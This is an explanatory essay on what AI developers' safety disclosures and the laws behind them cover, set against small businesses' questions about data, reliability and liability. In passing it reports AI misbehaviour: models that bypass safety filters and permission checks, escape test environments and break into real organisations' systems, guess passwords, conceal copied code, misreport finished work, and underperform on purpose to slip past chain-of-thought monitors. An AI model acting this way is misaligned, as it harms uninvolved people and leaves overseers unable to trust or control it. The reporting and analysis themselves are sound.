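# What AI safety evaluations measure and what ordinary users want assured

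## What AI developers publish about safety before a release

An AI safety disclosure is a public document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a model for danger, what it found and which safeguards it added. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish these documents alongside new models. The documents mainly cover catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, for instance from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They also cover misuse and signs that a model deceives the people it works for. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with invoices may have other questions, such as how often its answers are wrong, who can read the invoices and who pays for a mistake. People disagree about whether safety disclosures should answer those questions, and the answer depends partly on what the documents were meant to do.

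### Models, products and documents

A model is a trained network, a large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output. A product is what people use, and it combines a model with standing instructions, filters, tools and an interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those filters for vetted customers. A single product can also contain several models. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, from the research group tairc, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which a router sends each question to a faster model or to a slower reasoning model. A test of one model therefore may not describe the whole product.

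A developer is the company that trains a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own work or builds it into a product or service for others. If a dental practice puts a chatbot on its website, the practice is the deployer and the patient who types a question is the user. The distinction matters in law. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, singled out California's 2025 AI safety act because it places duties on developers, whereas other bills had targeted businesses that use AI tools with their customers.

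In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short structured statement of a model's intended uses, performance, testing conditions and known limitations. Many developers adopted the format but left parts of it blank. tairc cites a 2024 analysis by Weixin Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face, where the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those most often left empty. The system card came later and was meant to describe a whole system, including its filters, tools and conditions of use, but in practice the labels overlap. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, refers to Anthropic's system card as a "200+ page model card". Most of those pages cover tests, which range from weapons and cybersecurity to coding benchmarks and the model's own apparent welfare.

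Two other documents supplement the system card. A framework is a standing policy, written in advance, on which risks a developer will test for and what it will do about them. Anthropic also publishes a risk report, on a separate schedule, that assesses all of its models together. Google divides the material differently. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says that safety reports contain the full results and model cards summarise them.

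### Three families of tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give real help with a catastrophic act. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in biological and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with the model and grade its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median grade was 2, meaning the help would save an expert meaningful time. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology quiz with images, where experts averaged 0.221.

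For much of this work, the testers used an earlier version of the model that lacked the training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what it could do. The scores therefore estimate what a determined person might extract from the model without that training, rather than what a Fable subscriber would encounter. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous. Anthropic plans to retire one test, in which the model designs DNA fragments to get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that the score shows whether the designs would work biologically.

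Jailbreak tests check whether someone can get around a model's safeguards. For example, a tester whose request for working attack code has been refused may try again by disguising it as a scene in a novel or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also acknowledged that its cybersecurity filters block some legitimate work because it set them with a wide margin. A related test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for a user. This is probably the security test in the card most relevant to ordinary users, since the user is the victim.

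The third family, alignment assessment, looks for behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended, such as deception or disregard of instructions. A tester might set a task that the model cannot finish and check whether it reports the failure or claims success. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to make deliberately false statements when its standing instructions asked for them and the harm seemed low. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, it worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks switched off. This figure is a prevalence, meaning a rate of failure in actual use, though only within Anthropic. Most test scores do not measure prevalence,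 because testers choose the questions.

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. Outside evaluators also tested the model, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's findings on automated AI research were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment.

### From a test score to a release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how evaluation results are supposed to affect a release. It centers on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Google runs early-warning tests and sets an alert level intended to flag a model before it reaches the threshold. Once a model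 reaches it, staff add safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring, user verification and tighter security for the weights. They then estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. An internal governance body reviews that estimate together with a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and must give its approval before the model is released externally.

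Anthropic followed a similar sequence in its decision on Fable 5.1. It has a lower threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new types. It treated the model as past the lower threshold and applied real-time filters, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. It judged the catastrophic risk remaining after these measures to be low but "still not negligible". It placed the model below the higher threshold because of its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic then released the version with the stricter filters to the public.

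Developers use a good deal of judgement in these assessments. Anthropic states in its card's executive summary that the model has the lower-threshold capability, but says in the body that this is hard to establish with full confidence and that it is being conservative. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also allows itself to consider what rival models already offer, since its release adds less risk if a comparable public model has weaker safeguards. This is sound reasoning about marginal harm, but it means that one developer's laxity can lower the standard for another.

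Google limits the framework to severe risks in four areas: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. Google's other responsibility practices cover everything else. A model that often gets tax questions wrong would not reach any of the framework's thresholds, regardless of the results of Google's other reviews.

### What the law requires

California made much of this practice mandatory with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

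The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, reserves the term catastrophic risk for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The danger must be material and foreseeable, and a frontier model must play a material part in the harm. The incident must also take one of three forms:

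- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's definition almost word for word. Under either law, a million small losses from wrong answers would not count as a catastrophe, even if they totalled billions of dollars, because they would not arise from a single incident.

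The European Union's term, systemic risk, is wider, and its definition includes no casualty figure. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the Act by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is relevant only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

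All three regimes separate what the public can read from what only an authority receives.

| | Open to the public | Sent to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | From large developers: a risk framework and, with each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. From all frontier developers: release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions and a means of contact | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, by default every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days |
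| RAISE Act, New York | The same documents, with the framework "in detail"; a state list of registered large developers | The same internal-use summaries; critical safety incidents within 72 hours; a registration statement |
| AI Act and Code, EU | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model report where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Under the Code, a full safety and security report on the model; technical documentation on request |

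Both American laws let a developer meet the publication duty through a system card. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains the New York clause, which gives developers a reason to organise their cards around catastrophic risk, though they can include more. Both laws also permit redactions for trade secrets and security, and prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

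Much of what developers report to state governments is confidential. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will release only anonymised, aggregated accounts, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 made assessments of internally used models confidential instead of public. The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) puts the fines there at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives individuals no right to sue under it, but says the office in charge may consider further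 publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

European enforcement is stronger. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). EU law also reaches deployers and users more directly. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides for documentation that helps companies build a model into their own systems. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, a duty that any user can notice.

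### Assurances outside the safety documents

Much of what a customer might want to rely on is published outside the safety documents. A privacy policy explains what data a provider collects, how long it keeps the data and whether it uses them for training. Terms of service set the conditions of use and commonly limit what the provider will pay if something goes wrong. A business contract may offer firmer terms on data use and liability. Larger providers also run a status page that logs outages and a trust portal, which is a website with security certificates and audit reports for corporate buyers. These portals can also hold safety documents, such as the framework that explains Anthropic's compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code. A system card mostly reports findings, while a contract contains promises that a customer may be able to enforce.

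The person with the invoices is asking about data handling, reliability and accountability. Data handling covers how a provider stores what users type or upload, how long it keeps that material, who has access to it and whether it is used for training. Anthropic's card does cover which web pages the developer collected to build the model, but that is a separate matter. Reliability is how often a product gives correct answers and completes tasks properly in normal use, and whether it is available when people need it. System cards contain some evidence on this. For example, on factual questions without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Accountability concerns who must explain, correct and pay when an AI system causes a loss. If the dental practice's chatbot quotes a patient the wrong price, responsibility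 could fall on the practice, the firm that supplied the chatbot or the developer of the model inside it.

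## Three views of what safety disclosures should cover

The dental practice could look for its answers in contracts and privacy policies, or developers could put them in their safety documents. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued in detail that those documents should concentrate on catastrophic risk. The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), Britain's largest small-business group, wants AI providers to publish cards with answers to customers' questions about data, ownership and responsibility. A third approach is to give each kind of reader a different document. It has no single advocate, but OpenAI already publishes a short summary beside its system card, and the FSB's certification plan would add an outside check.

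### Keeping the focus on catastrophic risk

If a chatbot gives a shop the wrong delivery date, the shop bears most of the loss and can cancel its subscription. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims will include people who never used the product and have no subscription to cancel. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Competition for customers does little to reduce it because neither the seller nor the buyer bears it. Compensation would also do little, since no developer could make up for the deaths of thousands of people.

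Competition may even add to the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". But he doesn't think commercial pressure always works against safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Still, he concludes that voluntary effort is not enough, because "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

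The case also depends on access. Anyone can test how well a released chatbot answers questions about tax law, but outsiders need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or a version without refusal training. The results also have to come early. A warning about weapons is of little use after someone has built one, whereas a developer can still correct an arithmetic fault after customers complain.

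Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic at first asked lawmakers only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules risked "creating pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main dangers. If developers published their procedures, tests and incidents, researchers and the public could watch the risks emerge, and legislators could later write narrower rules. On this account, a system card serves mainly to give early warning to people who study or regulate AI, rather than to help customers choose a product.

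Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) turned this reasoning into a proposal. It covered only the largest developers, with possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. These developers would publish a system card summarising tests, results and safeguards, and a framework for handling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harms from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. When it endorsed California's law, Anthropic praised the law's flexibility for developers and its exemption for smaller companies.

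A year later, Anthropic asked for more in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which named four risks that developers should have to test for and report on: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose them because it considers the potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. A wrong figure on an invoice would generally not meet these criteria because, though plausible, it is rarely severe and usually easy to reverse.

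Anthropic also wants developers to publish risk reports every six months, with enough detail that a reader can follow most of the reasoning and reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. An outside evaluator would then publish a review stating whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with any key claim. This review is Anthropic's answer to the complaint that developers assess their own work. The proposed system card would also summarise a model's "capabilities and limitations" and its observed behaviour, so even this narrow scheme could cover reliability to some extent.

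By mid-2026 Amodei thought there was proof that AI posed real cybersecurity risks, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly. His November plan calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI improving itself without human involvement, and a slower pace across the industry. Stanton reports that companies would have to assess a model when they began training it or using it internally. The government could block a release, and sensitive findings would go to evaluators or regulators. The plan therefore relies heavily on inspection, and much of what inspectors learned would never reach customers.

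*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules that would suit its own business. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that resemble its existing practice, but that doesn't undermine the argument about bystanders.

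A more serious objection is that users may not be able to notice everyday errors or switch to another product, as this view assumes when it leaves those errors to the market. Witnesses before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee raised both problems in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Dave Sellick, an accountant who works with about 50 small companies and uses AI heavily, told MPs that the technology produces plausible answers, which may or may not be correct. A client who cannot check a tax calculation may learn of a mistake only when the tax authority writes. Paul Wilson, the FSB's policy director, pointed out that many small firms buy AI by subscription, so their ability to switch depends on the exit terms and on whether their other systems work with a rival product.

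Wilson also reported that people who use AI are more likely than non-users to believe that it gives inaccurate answers. Users evidently notice some errors but keep using the products, perhaps because the benefits outweigh the errors or because they expect the alternatives to be no better. Everyday errors can also affect people other than the customer. If a business relies on a chatbot for its tax return, a mistake can cost the government money as well as the business. If a dental practice's AI gives a patient the wrong price, the error affects someone who did not choose the AI supplier.

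Supporters of the narrow focus can accept all this and still want other rules to deal with it. Bad tax advice is a familiar harm, and courts can award money for it. Anthropic proposes that any federal rules on catastrophic risk should leave state law and private claims intact in other areas, and that compliance should not protect a developer from liability. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on those other rules existing. The United States has no comprehensive national privacy law, for example. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that the incoming Democratic Congress might revive the idea. But she expects its work on AI risk to focus on national security and break-ins at financial institutions and governments.

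### The break-ins of 2026

The argument about bystanders became less hypothetical in July 2026. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a security breach, and *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenAI then announced that its own models had broken out of a test environment and caused it.

Anthropic responded by reviewing records of more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three cases a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The company attributed the internet access to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment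 and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case from its own tests. It had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in these tests, and choosing a different chatbot would not have protected them. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases did not notice the intrusion. They could hardly have demanded information about a risk they had not detected, so they depended on the developer to look for it and tell them. This is strong evidence that some disclosures have to serve people who are not customers.

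It is weaker evidence for confining disclosures to catastrophes. Nothing in these accounts suggests harm anywhere near California's threshold for a catastrophe. The break-ins might also fall outside Anthropic's proposed definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", which includes theft of or malicious tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some kinds of deception that materially increase catastrophic risk. Amodei's November plan refers more loosely to "serious incidents", which might include them.

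The models did this during testing, so a system card published on release day could have informed the victims only afterward. The episodes therefore support Amodei's proposals for assessing risk during training and internal use more than they support any particular design for the card.

Critics quoted in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) blame many such events on security lapses by the companies. If they are right, outsiders need to know both what a model can do and how well its developer isolates its tests. The same timeline includes much smaller harms. In July, a Claude model working through sample tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. No catastrophic-risk threshold would capture an event like this, but it still took up a stranger's time and could have done more harm.

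### Organising disclosures around users' decisions

The FSB starts from the position of a business owner deciding whether to use an AI product and what to use it for. In June 2026 it asked the British government to make standardised "model cards" mandatory. These would share little more than a name with the technical model cards that developers already publish. Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says* lists what the new card would cover:

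- **Where the provider stores a firm's data.** A business that types customers' names into a chatbot has legal duties towards those customers, and the duties can depend on the country in which the data end up.
- **Whether the provider uses the data to train models.** An owner may be happy to share a draft advertisement for this purpose but not a client's accounts.
- **Who owns the outputs.** Wilson told MPs about a fashion business that considered using AI to design T-shirts and then drew back. It could not tell whether the design would belong to the business, to the client who wrote the prompt or to the AI provider.
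- **Who is responsible when things go wrong.** Keith Hickson, a security consultant quoted by Clark (2026), in *Trust gap threatens small business AI opportunities, FSB warns*, gives examples such as a chatbot that misinforms a customer or a report that contains false data. Small firms, he says, often have no clear process for dealing with such cases.

A provider can answer the questions about storage and training from its own records. The questions about ownership and responsibility are harder because the answers depend on contracts and on law that may be unsettled. A card can describe the provider's liability terms, but it cannot make them fair or guarantee that a court would uphold them. The FSB seems to recognise this, since it separately asks the government for rules on who is liable when AI tools make mistakes.

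The proposed card has no entry for accuracy, even though inaccurate answers are the top worry in the FSB's own survey. It addresses errors only in terms of who is responsible for them. A business could therefore read a complete card and still not know how often the product would get its invoices wrong.

*AI Essentials*, by the British cybersecurity company CyberSmart, suggests a longer list. It adds how long the provider keeps data, which security controls the customer can use, what other systems the product can connect to and act on, and how the provider reports incidents. It also includes changes to the underlying model, which could help a firm that checked a product in January but is using a different model under the same name by June. CyberSmart argues that one central set of profiles would save thousands of small firms from each investigating the same few suppliers.

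The FSB's case is about growth as well as protection. It estimates that wider and deeper use of AI by small firms could add more than £42 billion a year to the British economy, and argues that doubts about data and liability are holding firms back. Tina McKenzie, its policy chair, says in Business News Wales' *UK Government's AI Reset 'Must Build Trust Among Small Firms'* (2026) that too many firms "are asking basic questions about data, copyright and liability". The estimate gives the size of the possible gain but doesn't show that cards would produce it. As CyberSmart notes, the underlying productivity and revenue gains are self-reported associations, so the firms that gained most from AI may simply have been better run.

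Another argument for paying attention to users is more theoretical. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. They gave the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The text may look like any other work email, and the harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse all such messages, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

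*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, or standardised tests, and reaches the related conclusion that safety emerges from how systems, users and contexts interact. Most of the benchmarks ignore much of that interaction. The review found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

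The same model can pose different risks in different contexts. Safety engineers commonly treat risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, and the likelihood depends partly on how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose a model fails 2% of the difficult requests in a benchmark. If such requests make up one in 100 of the messages a deployer receives, it can expect about 20 failures of this kind in every 100,000 messages. If they make up one in 1,000, it can expect about two. The first deployer faces ten times the risk of the second, with the same model and benchmark score. Yu and colleagues found differences of about this size when they combined benchmark results with estimates of prevalence.

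Defenders of the catastrophic-risk focus have a good reply to part of this. Dangerous-capability evaluations look for the worst case, so the average user's habits matter much less. Yu and colleagues themselves note that GPT-5's abilities could enable harmful outputs such as weapon designs, whereas the much older GPT-2 could not produce them. A model's abilities limit how much it can help someone build a weapon, even though context determines whether anyone tries.

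The argument from context also creates a problem for the FSB's approach. If safety depends on the use, no standard card can tell an accountant and a florist how safe the same product will be for each of them. The problem may be smaller for the FSB's questions, which are mostly about terms and practices that vary less between users, but the answers still depend on the product. A provider might offer the same model in a free app and a business plan with different rules on storage and training, so the FSB's "model card" would need to be a product card, perhaps with a version for each plan.

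The FSB concedes that some of the information is already public. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on openness, quotes the Claude 4 system card's statement that the training data included data from users who had opted in. That answers one of the FSB's questions in general terms, but a shop owner would have to know that the system card existed and find the right sentence in it. The FSB complains that providers do not publish such facts consistently or accessibly. A standard format would let a buyer compare two suppliers.

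Amodei's worry about low-value compliance also applies here. Every extra heading takes staff time, and a mandatory card could fill up with safe legal wording that helps nobody. But Anthropic's main argument against rigid standards, that evaluation methods quickly go out of date, hardly applies to a question about where a company stores its data. The question will still make sense in five years, even if the answer changes. Answering it should also take little work for a company that already has to manage the storage. Anthropic's objection applies more to questions about reliability, because answering them would require tests that keep up with the models.

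### Different documents for different readers

A 200-page system card cannot easily serve both a biosecurity specialist and a café owner. A developer could keep the technical document for experts, add a short summary for the public, and have an outsider check the claims that neither reader can verify.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, is an example of the short layer. It makes seven points and links to the full system card. The first is that the model has reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI lists the protections it added in response, including stricter isolation and monitoring of internal use.

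The overview also includes unwelcome results that a company using it purely as advertising would probably have left for the full card. OpenAI reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Monitors check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told the new model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks.

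Ordinary users would find some of the overview relevant. OpenAI reports that the model is more resistant to prompt injection, less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data when it works on someone's computer, and more consistent in applying age-appropriate limits for users under 18. But most of these claims are comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the overview gives few figures. For example, it describes destructive actions as "significantly less likely" without stating how likely they are. It does not cover the rate of factual errors, the handling of customers' data or liability. Although the overview is short, a small-business owner would struggle with parts of it because it uses terms such as "steganographic CoT reasoning" and "Pareto improvement".

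Anthropic condenses its system cards in a similar way on its transparency hub, a website of short model reports. In both cases the developer has shortened a technical document whose subjects it had already chosen. A shorter version helps a busy official or journalist, but a customer with different questions needs a document that covers different subjects, so a layered system could still fail to satisfy the FSB.

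Certification would add an outside check. The FSB wants the British government to back a scheme called Responsible AI Essentials, modelled on Cyber Essentials, the certificate for basic cybersecurity. Wilson told the Business and Trade Committee that the scheme would help firms set limits on their use of AI and perhaps get insurance. The FSB has also asked for vouchers to help businesses adopt AI safely.

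The certificate that CyberSmart outlines would be easy to misread, because an assessor would certify the business that uses AI, not the model. It would mean that the business had basic controls for approving AI tools, protecting its information and limiting what the tools can do. It would not cover copyright, discrimination or every other legal question. For the dental practice, it might show a patient that the practice manages its chatbot sensibly, but not that the chatbot gets prices right. Clark reports that the FSB also wants official accreditation to help firms identify trustworthy AI tools. That would be much harder, because the assessor would have to judge the products.

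CyberSmart proposes scaling the checks to the risk. A business using a writing assistant with no sensitive information would answer relatively few questions, while one whose AI can search internal records, run code or change business systems would answer more. The FSB favours self-assessment with an independent audit, whereas CyberSmart suggests that an assessor review selected evidence and reserve technical testing for the riskier systems. As a cybersecurity company, CyberSmart might sell services related to such a scheme, but it acknowledges the obstacles. Only 3% of small businesses held a Cyber Essentials certificate in 2025, with cost and time among the reasons. If large customers demanded an AI certificate, the firms least able to afford it could lose business.

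According to CyberSmart, the British government consulted on a simpler self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, but decided not to publish it in its proposed form after hearing that firms wanted plainer language and more practical guidance. CyberSmart would start with a free toolkit of small, practical steps and leave certification to firms that need to prove something to customers.

One risk of layering is that most people will read only the short version, and the developer decides what goes into it. The developer can satisfy the law by publishing bad news only in the long document, where few customers will see it. An outside reviewer could check the summary against the full card, but Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer. Its suggested remedies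 include government ratings of evaluators, shared funding and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment. Anthropic designed these for reviews of catastrophic risk, but they would work equally well for checks on a public summary.

### Where the views part

The positions overlap more than their different emphases suggest. The FSB doesn't ask developers to drop tests for weapons or cyberattacks, and Wilson told MPs that the government should regulate large AI models at source. Anthropic wants to preserve the laws that deal with other harms. The remaining disagreements are largely about facts.

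The case for restructuring would be weaker if system cards already gave substantial space to errors, privacy and everyday use. It also depends on what users and small businesses want to know, which may differ from what an industry group or a developer assumes. Disclosing reliability is technically difficult because a developer would need to state an error rate before release that still held in a dentist's or an accountant's work. Testing a model cannot settle how data is handled or who is responsible for mistakes, because these depend on promises and laws. The two sides also disagree about the effects of change, with one predicting that wider disclosures would draw effort away from catastrophic risk and the other that clearer disclosures would help people choose better products.

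## How much space published evaluations give to users' concerns

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a little over one page on how often the model gets facts wrong and 27 pages on the model's apparent welfare. Page counts like these understate how much developers cover users' concerns, because a good deal that would interest a user appears under headings about alignment or capabilities. But the card has no heading for data storage, outages or liability.

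### A page count of one system card

The main text of Anthropic's card runs from page 11 to page 205. The last column of the table below is a generous count of the pages relevant to ordinary use. It includes pages on mental health, children's safety, bias, elections, prompt injection, misleading statements to users, the model's behaviour when operating a computer, office and legal work, health questions and languages other than English. It leaves out coding and science benchmarks, although many people use the model for these.

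| Section of the card | Pages | Share of main text | Pages bearing on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and training data | 3 | 2% | 0 |
| Catastrophic-risk evaluations | 31 | 16% | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | 7% | 0 |
| Harmful requests and user wellbeing | 18 | 9% | 13 |
| Safety of agents | 13 | 7% | 9 |
| Alignment | 49 | 25% | 12 |
| Model welfare | 27 | 14% | 0 |
| Capabilities | 40 | 21% | 8 |
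| **Total** | **195** | | **42** |

The sections on catastrophic risk and cybersecurity together fill 45 pages, less than a quarter of the text. Alignment alone takes up more pages. On a generous count, material for ordinary users fills 42 pages, or about a fifth. If only the section on factual errors is counted, which consists of two charts and two short paragraphs, the share falls to around half of one percent.

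Anthropic seems to have kept this outline for its next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the November card by section number, in the same order: catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agents, alignment. He found no meaningful change in the account of training. Honesty is still a small part of the alignment section. Escapes from test environments and the model's readiness to publish harmful code in public software libraries now have their own numbered sections. Both subjects come from the summer's break-ins rather than from questions small businesses had asked.

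### What the headings hide

The alignment section has the evidence for an accountant who wants to know whether the model will claim to have reconciled accounts when it hasn't. For its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic had one AI model put the new model through about 4,100 sessions of simulated work and conversation, based on some 2,100 written scenarios. Another model scored the results on several dozen kinds of behaviour. These included false claims of completed work, misreporting what a file contains, leaving out facts the user would clearly find important, flattery, and actions that go beyond what the user asked for and are hard to reverse. The new model misreported files and other inputs significantly less often than its predecessors and was also less likely to flatter.

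The accountant would learn from this that the model has improved, but not how often it still fails. The judge scores every session on almost every behaviour, so a conversation about someone's savings also gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic warns that the scores depend heavily on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing one model with another. It also notes that its scenarios do not mirror real use and that most are in English.

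The same section reports actual rates in its review of the model's training. An automated check looked for training tasks in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. Among tasks that both models had attempted, it flagged 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic designed the check to catch only clear-cut cases, so the true rates may be higher. The tasks were also training exercises rather than customers' work.

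Some of the findings most relevant to a business appear where its owner is unlikely to look. Anthropic describes one test under a heading about training environments. The model had to complete a task on a computer but reached a login screen and had no password. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain the credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways to break through in about 20% of runs. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training tasks that had rewarded it. An audit then found that around half of the computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such shortcuts, and the company withdrew those environments from future training until it could improve them.

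The test shows what the model does when the honest course is to stop and ask, so the 100% figure doesn't mean the model tries to break into accounts in daily work. Still, a business that lets an AI system operate its computers would want to know the result, and the executive summary does not mention the test.

It also leaves out a test of whether the model admits to copying. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks in which the files already contained a finished solution, for example in an earlier version of the software. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The sample was small, and the rates for several other Claude models were not statistically different. For a customer paying for original code, this result matters more than most benchmark scores, because the copied code might be out of date or belong to someone else.

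The capabilities section also contains evidence for users, with about five pages on office documents, legal work, business automation and other professional tasks, and two on health. These tests measure whether the model can do a job, which is close to what a buyer means by reliability. Developers usually present such results as achievements, but a customer may notice that a model that completes 80% of a set of office tasks fails at the other 20%.

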